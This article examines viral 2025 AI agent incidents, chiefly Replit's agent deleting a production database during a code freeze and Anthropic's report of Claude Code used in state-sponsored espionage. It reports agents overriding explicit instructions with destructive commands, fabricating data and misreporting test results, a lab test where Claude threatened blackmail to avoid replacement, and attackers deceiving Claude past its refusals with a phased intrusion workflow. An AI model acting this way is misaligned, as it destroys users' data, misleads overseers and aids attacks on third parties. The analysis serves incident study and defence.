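# Viral AI agent mishaps and misuse incidents on X in 2025

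## What kinds of AI agent incident circulated on X in 2025?

In 2025, several accounts of AI agents doing damage, or of people using them to do damage, spread widely on X (formerly Twitter). Two became much better known than the rest. In July, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, wrote that Replit's coding agent had deleted his database. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The two accounts describe different kinds of harm and rest on different kinds of evidence.

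### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a surrounding program executes it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. A chatbot instead returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent's tools may include a command line, a web browser, an email account or a live database, and whoever sets up the agent usually supplies the passwords and keys for them.

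A chatbot's bad advice about deleting files does nothing until somebody follows it. An agent's bad command takes effect at once, with the user's own permissions, and perhaps before the user has read it. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, call agent failures "system failures" for this reason: the model's behaviour does damage only in combination with credentials, tool access and delegated authority. They class the Replit agent as merely "semi-autonomous". It was working on a task that its user had given it, but it issued several consequential commands without asking for approval of each one. (The team's employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they declare.)

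Such access is now common. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

Several of the 2025 cases involved "vibe coding", which means making software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language, with little or no reading of the code. A programmer who reads each command has some chance of stopping a deletion before it runs. Vibe coding takes away this safeguard because the user may not recognise the command as a deletion.

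A *mishap* is harm that an agent causes without its user intending it. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. The difference is the person's intent, which the agent's actions alone may not reveal. An agent that scans a network and copies out a database does much the same thing for a hired security tester as for a spy. Some cases can involve both mishap and misuse. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data to an outsider. If an attacker had used the flaw, the user would have suffered a mishap through someone else's misuse. Kumar and colleagues classify the case as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

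Much of what people publish about AI agents going wrong concerns harm that could happen. Of the catalogue's 487 records, 285 are research demonstrations or security flaws that researchers or vendors disclosed, and only five of those involved real harm. Another 92 are failures with no adversary, 87 of which hurt a real party. The remaining 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild, and 92 of them hurt a real party.

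### The main cases

The July and November deletion dates below come from the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page and its entries *Incident 1178* and *Incident 1433* (2026). The December dates are those of posts on X collected in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026).

- **18 July:** Replit's agent deletes Lemkin's production database, the one that his live application used, during a code freeze, a period in which no changes to a program are allowed.
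- **21 July:** Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, destroys files belonging to the product manager Anuraag Gupta.
- **November:** Anthropic announces the espionage campaign and labels the group behind it GTG-1002.
- **27 November:** Antigravity, Google's coding environment with a built-in agent, wipes a user's entire D: drive.
- **27 December:** A user reports that Claude deleted a mobile app's directory while investigating a build.
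- **29 December:** A user reports that Replit's agent wiped a codebase during a test run and lied about it.
- **30 December:** A user reports that Claude deleted a database while changing its structure.

Laboratory tests also went viral, especially one in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document on a model's abilities and risks that accompanies its release). Anthropic placed the model in a fictional company, where it threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Nobody was at risk, and the news site Common Dreams contrasted blackmail in controlled conditions with cases that users met "in the wild".

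### Two routes to X

Lemkin posted screenshots on X while the trouble was still unfolding, which is the most familiar way for these stories to reach the site. Some deletions were first reported elsewhere. Gupta filed a detailed account on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the Antigravity user wrote on Reddit, from where the story spread to X.

A screenshot of an agent session can show which commands ran and what the agent wrote about them, but outsiders can't see anything outside the frame, such as the user's earlier instructions, the agent's permissions, or whether a backup existed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways such a post can mislead: someone may have doctored the image, exaggerated the circumstances, mistaken an ordinary error for deceit, or presented an experiment as a real event. They put more trust in the links that chatbots generate for sharing a conversation, which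 they regard as impossible to fake. But those links only cover conversations in a chat window, so people who run agents on a command line are left with screenshots. Gupta also attached what purports to be the text of the whole session, which lets readers follow the commands in order, although anyone can edit a text file.

The agent's own confession is the weakest part of this evidence. According to the AI Incident Database, Gemini CLI generated a message admitting an "unacceptable, irreversible failure", and the one press report in the database's file put a confession in the headline. A model produces an apology the same way it produces any other text, and has no privileged record of why it acted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues urge caution even with a model's written reasoning, which does not reliably reflect the processes behind its output. The Replit case is a concrete reason for doubt,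 because the agent reportedly told Lemkin, incorrectly, that it was impossible to return to an earlier saved state.

Only someone with other records of an incident, usually the vendor, can confirm it. Replit changed its agent after the July incident, which is some evidence that the company broadly accepted the complaint. Google responded to the Antigravity post by saying it was aware of the report and was investigating, but it did not confirm any of the post's claims.

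The espionage campaign, by contrast, became public through an AI company's announcement of its own investigation. An AI company can see activity across many accounts and sessions, so it can connect events that look unrelated to each victim. A victim may notice an intrusion without learning that an agent carried it out, and the intruder has every reason to keep quiet. Such misuse might not become public unless the company reports it, which helps explain why users' posts are almost entirely about mishaps, while an AI company reported the best-known case of misuse.

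The drawback is that outsiders see only the company's finished account. They cannot read the attackers' prompts, count the targets, or test the company's reasoning for naming a culprit. Security investigators can partly address this by publishing indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to check whether they were hit. Even then, the company decides what to disclose and when, and it is reporting on the use of its own product.

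### What the incident databases record

Two public collections record such stories. Editors at the AI Incident Database group published reports of the same event under one number. The Replit deletion is Incident 1152, with five reports, and its entry has "reportedly" in nearly every claim. Gupta's case has one press report and a link to his log. When a new case has the same causes, harms and AI system as an earlier one, the editors file it under the earlier case as a "variant", so that repetitions do not raise the incident count.

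The number of reports on an incident measures press interest. The AI Incident Database's *X (Twitter) users* page lists 34 reports on the antisemitic posts that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published on X on 8 July 2025. That is nearly seven times the number for the Replit incident, although Grok's posts destroyed no data.

The dates of new records do not track the dates of events. The editors created the Antigravity entry on 28 March 2026, four months after the drive disappeared. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 new incident numbers from February to April 2026 and warned that they did not all describe events from those months. In the next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), Atherton counted 148 from May to July. The rise may be due as much to the editors' workload as to AI.

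The other collection is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Software gathers news articles, groups those that cover the same event, and summarises and classifies each event. The OECD states that the results are not its official views. On 5 December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could have caused harm.

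Entries in this monitor vary widely in scope. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* combines Gupta's lost files with a separate security flaw that allowed silent data theft. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) covers a study of nearly 700 cases in a single entry. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share doesn't measure how often agents fail.

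Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of times people used the agents. The databases don't have the second number, and they include only failures that somebody noticed and published and that an editor or a program then found. Kumar and colleagues show how misleading percentages calculated from such records can be. Among their 336 records of generative AI agents that took some action, 24 per cent involved real harm. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40 per cent, although no agent behaved differently. Real harm also appears in 54 per cent of records on fully autonomous systems and 8 per cent of those on assistants, mostly because the records on assistants are nearly all security flaws and demonstrations, while those on autonomous systems include many field events. Kumar and colleagues also point out that people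 seldom report controls that worked.

Larger samples are also selective. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) extracts 695 agent incidents from the 3,754 records of the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. This sample is useful for classifying failures, but it favors incidents that the press chose to cover. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) instead uses 163,487 Reddit posts by 82,951 users, and cautions that those users may not represent everyone who works with agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) goes further than such material allows when it describes high-profile failures as "not isolated anomalies but systematic symptoms of evaluation gaps". A list of failures shows that they happen, but judging whether they are anomalies would also require evidence from the sessions that nobody wrote about.

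### A count made from posts on X

*Scheming in the wild* is the most systematic attempt to count cases on X itself. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, produced it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The study uses "scheming" to mean the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer does not share. It also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may meet only one part of that definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

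Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they found 3,391,950 such posts. A cheap language model discarded the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the text and images of each remaining post and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. It was instructed to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more, and 698 incidents remained after the team merged posts about the same event.

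Merging posts about the same incident matters a great deal when stories go viral. One story from early 2026, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounts for 112 of the 895 posts.

The headline result was growth:

| | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
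| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Incidents grew much faster than complaints, so growing dissatisfaction with AI in general does not explain the increase. But several new agents came out in those months, and more people using agents for more tasks would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved the same way as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate wider use from changes in the models or in how people report incidents.

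The individual cases are also weaker than the total suggests. Of the 698, 516 scored exactly 5, a mark that the scoring guide allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or "some credibility concerns". One case scored 8 and none scored 9. To test the scoring, two experts marked 52 posts that the team had picked by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.70 for agreement with each other and Claude scored 0.77 for agreement with their consensus, which is respectable for a small sample.

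The handling of Replit shows how an old viral story can be counted as a new incident. Software had grouped five posts, dated from October 2025 to January 2026, as one incident, but the team split them into five on review. Going by their descriptions, two of the posts retell the July deletion, which happened before the study began; one is a round-up of misbehavior by several agents; and two concern the same wiped codebase. Three or four extra incidents make little difference to a total of 698, but the team reviewed only groups of three or more posts, so other retellings may also have been counted.

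The total is not a count of 2025's agent incidents, because it starts in October, includes chatbots, and deliberately excludes misuse such as the espionage campaign. X also over-represents technology professionals, and developers whose employers forbid sharing transcripts will not post them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of such behaviours is almost certainly higher than their count. They found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their cases, which they attribute to journalists covering only newsworthy ones.

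The work has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts the Observatory's count for July 2026 at more than 300 incidents, nearly double June's. June's count must therefore have been well below the 319 of February and March, so unless the method changed, the monthly count has fallen and risen again since the spring.

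## What happened when coding agents deleted users' data?

Lemkin's case is the best documented of the 2025 deletions because he was already posting on X about his project when it went wrong. Lemkin, a software investor, wanted to see whether he could build a working app in 30 days with Replit, a service for building and hosting apps in a web browser. Replit's agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

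### The Replit deletion in order

Lemkin's early posts were enthusiastic. On 12 July, he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours, and by 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he had spent $607.70 in three and a half days on top of a $25 monthly plan, and he expected to spend about $8,000 a month at that rate. He said he wasn't even mad about the cost.

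Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent was already overwriting the app without being asked, generating false reports and filling the database with made-up people. Lemkin later complained that it had spent a whole day hiding bugs behind fake data and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of a program. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, one of the agent's reports wrongly showed almost every part of the system working.

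Lemkin responded with stricter instructions. His file of standing orders to the agent, replit.md, came to include the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and a requirement that the agent show him every proposed change first. He also declared a code freeze.

On 18 July, Lemkin found the database empty. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) quotes the agent's first message about the loss, which said that the system had worked at his last login but that something had since "cleared the data". When Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without his permission. A script with that name usually changes a database's tables to match the structure defined in the code, which can delete records. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue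 during code freeze*.

The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, making it impossible to roll back to an earlier saved state. This was false, and on 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Four days later, Hackaday still reported that Replit had no rollback feature and that everything was lost.

Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both could be describing the same event, since the rollback feature was Replit's and Lemkin seems to have used it.

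He went back to building the same day. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

### Were the invented users a cover-up?

In many retellings, the coding agent invented fake users after it deleted the database. The headline of Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) continues "and lies to cover its tracks", and SFist describes the false reports and user data as an attempt to hide the deletion.

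The chronology suggests that the agent began fabricating data before the deletion. Gil reports that the agent was inventing people by day four, about half a week before the records vanished. Hackaday also places Lemkin's fight against synthetic data before the deletion. Before he posted about the empty database, Lemkin himself complained that fake data had covered up "bugs and issues".

The 4,000 fictional people are harder to date. The figure comes from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, and neither The Register nor Cybernews gives a date for their creation. They probably belong with the earlier fabrications, but they could be later. The Register's July report puts the fake data before the deletion, but its December article on another deletion, *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), reverses the order, saying that Replit's agent deleted the database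 and then produced fake data to hide its mistakes.

Lemkin accused the agent of hiding the deletion itself. The better evidence for that charge is the first message, which left out the agent's role, and the false statement about the rollback.

### Why the freeze did not hold

A code freeze normally works through permissions, so the system rejects changes no matter who sends them. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the text the model read before producing its next command. Such an instruction makes a forbidden command less likely, but however often it is repeated, the surrounding program will still run the command if the model produces it. SaaStr's own account mentions eleven separate warnings in capital letters during the freeze, though The Register says those warnings were about the invented people.

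The other fault was in Replit's design. Developers usually keep a development database, full of test records, separate from the production database. In an announcement that PulseAugur reproduces, Replit wrote that its apps had until then used "a single database for both development and live customer data". SaaStr admits that its team never suspected this.

The agent needed no special access to reach the live records, because a routine development command ran directly on them. If development and production had used separate databases, Lemkin would have lost only some test data when the agent broke the freeze, and few people outside the project would have heard about it.

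### What Replit promised and what it changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on X on 20 July, confirming that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and calling this unacceptable. He wrote that the team had worked over the weekend and had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. He also promised staging environments, which are realistic copies of an app for testing changes, and a chat-only mode for planning without changing the code. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He said Replit would refund Lemkin and conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened.

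Replit delivered most of the product changes. Heise reported that separate databases were in beta testing within days. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation, and it redesigned the database screen to make development and production easier to tell apart. The chat-only mode became Plan Mode.

By mid-2026, *Production Databases*, a page in Replit's manual, stated that the agent cannot modify the production database at all. For most apps, the agent can read live data only through a read-only copy, according to Replit's *Development and production*. However, if the agent deletes a table or column from the development database, the deletion carries over to production when the user publishes the app. The user has to publish the update, but a vibe coder may not know what is in it.

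Tom's Hardware took the planning mode to mean that a freeze command would now work. SaaStr was more doubtful, with good reason. The agent cannot edit anything in planning mode, but once the user switches back to building, nothing enforces an order to leave part of the app alone.

Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem. The closest substitute is a short blog post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, which mentions Lemkin's case and lists new safety features. Masad also gave Fast Company an interview. Replit would have had the logs, but without a postmortem, outsiders have had to reconstruct the deletion from screenshots and the agent's own messages.

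### A rogue agent or an unread manual?

Lemkin accused the agent of going "rogue" and lying. He asked how anyone could use a tool in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database".

The Stack was the sharpest sceptic. It noted that Replit's quick-start guide said the rollback feature reversed database changes, so Lemkin could have ignored the agent and read the manual. It thought "production" was a grand word for a pet project. It also noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and left open whether he was "trolling for engagement". flyingpenguin's blog post *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* made a similar criticism ("RTFM" is a rude instruction to read the manual). In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software developer Goedecke mentions another suspicion circulating at the time, that the story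 was a little too shareable to be entirely real.

Masad's reply rules out that last suspicion, because Replit had its own records and a strong commercial reason to dispute the story, yet it confirmed the central fact. The point about the manual is fair, but reading it would only have helped Lemkin with the recovery, not prevented the deletion. Lemkin himself said the app was a demo, though it held real data. The practical harm was therefore small, particularly since the records were recovered. But this doesn't make the agent's behaviour any better, because Replit's paying customers used the same design.

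The missing prompts are a more serious gap, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether Lemkin gave the agent conflicting orders, such as to change nothing and also to fix a fault.

"Rogue" is a reasonable word if it means only that the agent acted against clear instructions. Saying it "lied" is a stronger claim, because lying requires knowing the truth. Masad's explanation suggests that the agent did not know the truth about the rollback. Without the documentation, by his account, the model produced a plausible falsehood and presented it as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. The false test reports look worse, because the agent presumably had access to the real results. But Lemkin's proof that the agent lied deliberately was that it had "finally admitted" doing so, and that kind of admission is poor evidence.

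Lemkin soon softened his position. He welcomed Masad's changes as "mega improvements" and told Nolan he should have challenged the agent's claim about the database. On 22 July he warned on X that anyone using agents must understand exactly what data they can touch, "because they will touch it". He kept using Replit, although Tom's Hardware had reported that he would not trust it with further projects.

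By late 2025 he was an advocate for Replit. In SaaStr's *The day AI agents stopped being tools and became my team* (2025), he describes more than ten Replit-built apps with over 750,000 uses, and blames the July failure on an app that was too complex and an agent that was too immature. In 2026 he hosted Masad at SaaStr's conference to discuss the agents that now run much of his business. Replit also features him in a customer case study. These ties are a reason to discount his later praise somewhat, but they don't cast doubt on what he reported in July, when he was publicly attacking the company.

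People were still arguing over who is to blame when an agent deletes data in April 2026, when Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote on X that an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the Claude model behind it, while much of the response blamed Crane.

### Why "I panicked" explains little

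The most quoted line from the Replit story is the agent's statement that it ran the command because it "panicked" when it saw an empty database. Many reports repeated this as the cause.

According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin obtained the confession by asking the agent to confirm that it had wiped the database during the freeze and without his permission. His question contained the whole accusation, and the agent's reply largely repeated it. He then asked for a severity score, which the agent put at 95 out of 100, and, as Goedecke notes, for a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team. The most likely text to follow such an accusation is a mortified employee's apology, and human writing has many examples of people saying they panicked.

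Research on models' explanations of themselves supports this doubt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method people learn at school, carrying the one, which did not match the computation they had traced.

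In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested the reasoning that models write out before they answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. An apology that a model writes afterwards, at the demand of an angry user, is unlikely to be more reliable than this reasoning.

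There is some evidence, however, that a model's reports about itself can be connected to what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer along with Claude Opus 4, correctly detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. That rate is too low for an agent's own explanation to establish why it deleted a database.

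The Replit confession also has problems. The agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work", although Lemkin had been on the project for little more than a week. The order of events is also puzzling. If the database was already empty when the agent looked, the command it ran next cannot have emptied it. A failed query may have only made the database look empty before the command deleted the data, but the confession is too unclear to confirm this.

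An agent's account of its actions is more useful than its account of its motives, because people can check the actions. A log would show whether `npm run db:push` ran, when it ran and what the tables held beforehand, but not whether the agent panicked.

### Gemini CLI and Antigravity

The two Google cases are better explained, particularly the first. Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI by having it rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. According to his analysis, reported in WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025), the agent's command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded and began to move the files.

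On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file instead. The first file therefore took the name of the missing folder, and each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last file survived. Checking that the folder existed would have prevented this. The agent's confession of "gross incompetence" did not explain any of these steps.

The Antigravity user, a Greek photographer whom The Register calls Tassos M, was not a developer and wanted a program to sort pictures by rating. While working on it, the agent tried to clear the project's cache of temporary files, but by its own account it ran the delete command on the top level of the D: drive instead of the project folder. The command bypassed the Recycle Bin. Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking first. He accepted part of the blame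 but argued that Google was also at fault for building a system with no guard against such an obviously dangerous command.

| | Replit agent | Gemini CLI | Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First posted** | X | GitHub, in a post since deleted | Reddit |
| **Lost for good** | Apparently none of the records | Every file moved except the last | The drive's contents, though most had copies elsewhere |
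| **Maker's reply** | Apology, refund and changes to the product | None in the press reports | Google was "actively investigating" |

Lemkin's case involved the least permanent data loss but drew the fullest response. He had a large audience, and Replit's chief executive answered him on X within two days. Gupta lost more data and seems to have received no public answer.

Gupta's session log is still the most useful evidence of the three for finding a cause. Tassos published a video of his Antigravity console, which is better than a single screenshot, but the account of the misdirected command still relies on the agent's apology ("I am deeply, deeply sorry").

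Such apologies have continued to appear in reports of these incidents. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and the headline again came from the apology.

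## What did Anthropic report about the espionage campaign?

Almost everything publicly known about the espionage campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a 13-page report that the company released on 13 November with a blog post of the same title. Anthropic also announced the case on X, where it said the attack "has significant implications for cybersecurity in the age of AI agents" (quoted in Smith, *Anthropic says it 'disrupted' what it calls 'the first documented case'*, 2025). The report includes diagrams and worked examples, but no transcripts, logs or names of victims.

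### From detection to publication

Anthropic's threat intelligence team detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Anthropic has "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but The Record pointed out in *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* that Anthropic's report did not explain why it was confident.

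The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. In *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again*, The Verge reported that four victims lost data, citing the Wall Street Journal, and that the US government was not among those breached. Most of the attempts therefore seem to have failed, though Anthropic could see only what the attackers did through Claude.

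### Who did what in the six phases

Before the attacks began, people had to build a framework, a program that ran several copies of Claude at once, tracked their results and moved each operation from one phase to the next. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and the most "human intensive" (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The operators also deceived Claude about their purpose, since Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful work.

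Anthropic divides what happened next into six phases:

| Phase | Claude's work | The operators' work | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Choosing targets** | Very little | Chose the organisations and entered them into the framework | People made the choice themselves |
| **2. Reconnaissance** | Mapped the systems of several targets at the same time | Gave the initial direction and received a summary | According to Klein, a person reviewed the results before the next phase |
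| **3. Finding weaknesses** | Looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested whether it would work | Read Claude's findings and recommendations | Required before Claude used a flaw to break in |
| **4. Moving through the network** | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials | Required for access to especially sensitive systems |
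| **5. Collecting data** | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Reviewed what Claude had found | Required for the final choice of data to take |
| **6. Keeping records** | Documented the operation throughout | Used the records to resume work and plan further steps | None reported |

The records let a new operator take over without reconstructing earlier work, and Claude could resume an operation after a break of days. Anthropic found some evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions produced the intelligence it wanted, in which case the spying may have continued without Claude.

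Two examples in the report show how Claude and the human operator divided the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, breaking in and exploring the network, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes on review. In both examples, the operator's share was at most about a seventh of the total time. These figures exclude the time people spent building the framework.

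In its blog post, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. A person can stop an intrusion in a few minutes, but can't check several hours of work in detail in that time. The operators therefore had real control over whether an attack went ahead, but much less over how Claude carried it out.

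Anthropic's descriptions of these approvals do not match exactly. One passage in the November report says people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through a network, while another limits their authorisation to particularly sensitive systems. The accounts of the data theft also differ. In the report's database example, Claude downloads the results in the sixth of nine steps, and the operator's approval appears only at the end. But *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's later analysis of the same group, says a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine. Practice may have differed between victims. The difference matters because the download is when a victim loses its data, and the database example suggests that Claude could reach that step before anyone had approved it.

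### The claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work

Anthropic reported that AI carried out "approximately 80 to 90 percent of all tactical work independently" and that humans contributed 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. "Tactical work" seems to mean carrying out the individual steps of an attack, as opposed to choosing targets and deciding whether to proceed. Anthropic's blog post claims more broadly that AI performed 80 to 90 per cent of "the campaign". This is harder to reconcile with Klein's remark about the framework, because building it was also part of the campaign.

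Anthropic bases the figure on the volume of requests to Claude, their speed and the pattern of activity. At the peak, the attackers' system made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's blog post originally gave the rate as thousands per second, which the company corrected a day after publication. No person could type instructions that fast, so the rate is good evidence that software was giving Claude its instructions. It does not show how much of the useful work Claude did and how much was done by the ordinary hacking tools it was operating.

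The other evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it put out. Anthropic takes this to confirm that the model was analysing stolen information, not writing explanations for a human reader. That reading is plausible, but this evidence is weaker because summarising a long document produces the same imbalance.

None of these measurements gives a percentage by itself, and Anthropic does not publish its calculation. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. One operator replacing all ten would fit the upper end of the estimate, but Anthropic does not disclose how many operators there were.

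Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Whether that is fair depends on what counts as substantial. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" because it still needed a human operator.

### The limits that Anthropic disclosed

According to Anthropic's report, Claude "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data. Some of the credentials it claimed to have obtained did not work, and some of its supposedly critical discoveries were public information. The attackers had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

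This is much the same fault Lemkin encountered when Replit's agent gave him false reports, but here it helped the victims. It also means that Claude's records cannot prove a theft took place, so the reliability of Anthropic's count of intrusions depends on how well Anthropic checked them. The report states that investigators "validated" the intrusions but does not explain how.

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers use, and wrote little malicious software of their own. Their custom work went mainly into connecting Claude to those tools. Anthropic considers this a reason for concern because other groups could build a similar system. The report describes Claude doing familiar work quickly, against many targets at once, which is poor evidence that it could invent new kinds of attack.

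Critics soon argued that the report gave too little detail for outsiders to assess, and its general warnings go further than its evidence. For example, Anthropic writes that less experienced and less well-resourced groups "can now potentially perform large-scale attacks of this nature", but the case in the report involved what Anthropic calls a "well-resourced, professionally coordinated operation", so it could not show what a less capable group could do.

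### How Anthropic responded

Besides banning the accounts, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared information with the authorities and industry partners. It improved its classifiers, the automated tools that flag suspicious use of its models, and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Earlier detection was needed because the attackers' sustained activity exposed them only after they had broken into some of their targets.

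Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026 Anthropic had added safeguards to its most capable models that could block a prohibited request as it arrived, and was developing ways to recognise long chains of autonomous actions. Individual requests can look harmless, so a filter that examines each one separately may miss an attack that is obvious from the whole sequence.

Anthropic also explained why it continues to release models that people can misuse in this way. It said that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and that its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case.

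### How the campaign differed from "vibe hacking"

Anthropic had described a similar case less than three months earlier. According to its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, a cybercriminal had used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", by analogy with vibe coding.

The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The attacker threatened to publish the data Claude had extracted, rather than locking victims' files as ransomware gangs usually do. Anthropic reports demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although it writes elsewhere in the report that some exceeded $500,000. The ransom notes in the report are simulations Anthropic's team made for illustration.

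The attacker kept standing instructions for Claude in a file, much as Lemkin did for Replit's agent, but Claude still made many of the choices within those instructions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a summary of the August report, Claude decided which data to take, used victims' financial records to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic banned the accounts and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign about three weeks after publication.

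In November, Anthropic called the espionage campaign an escalation because people were less involved even though the attack was larger. In the extortion case, it wrote, "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations", and the attacker had started with compromised remote-access connections into the victims' networks. In the espionage campaign, Claude found flaws in the targets' systems and used them to get in. Anthropic also believed this was the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value intelligence targets, including major technology companies and government agencies.

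The contrast was less sharp in August, when Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case, according to an excerpt on OODA Loop, a security news site. The two descriptions are compatible, because an agent can carry out every step while a person decides what it does next. But they emphasise opposite things, and Anthropic called the use of AI "unprecedented" both times. The change between the two cases is best understood as a person having to step in less often. Anthropic gives no percentage for the August case, so readers can't tell from its reports how much less often.

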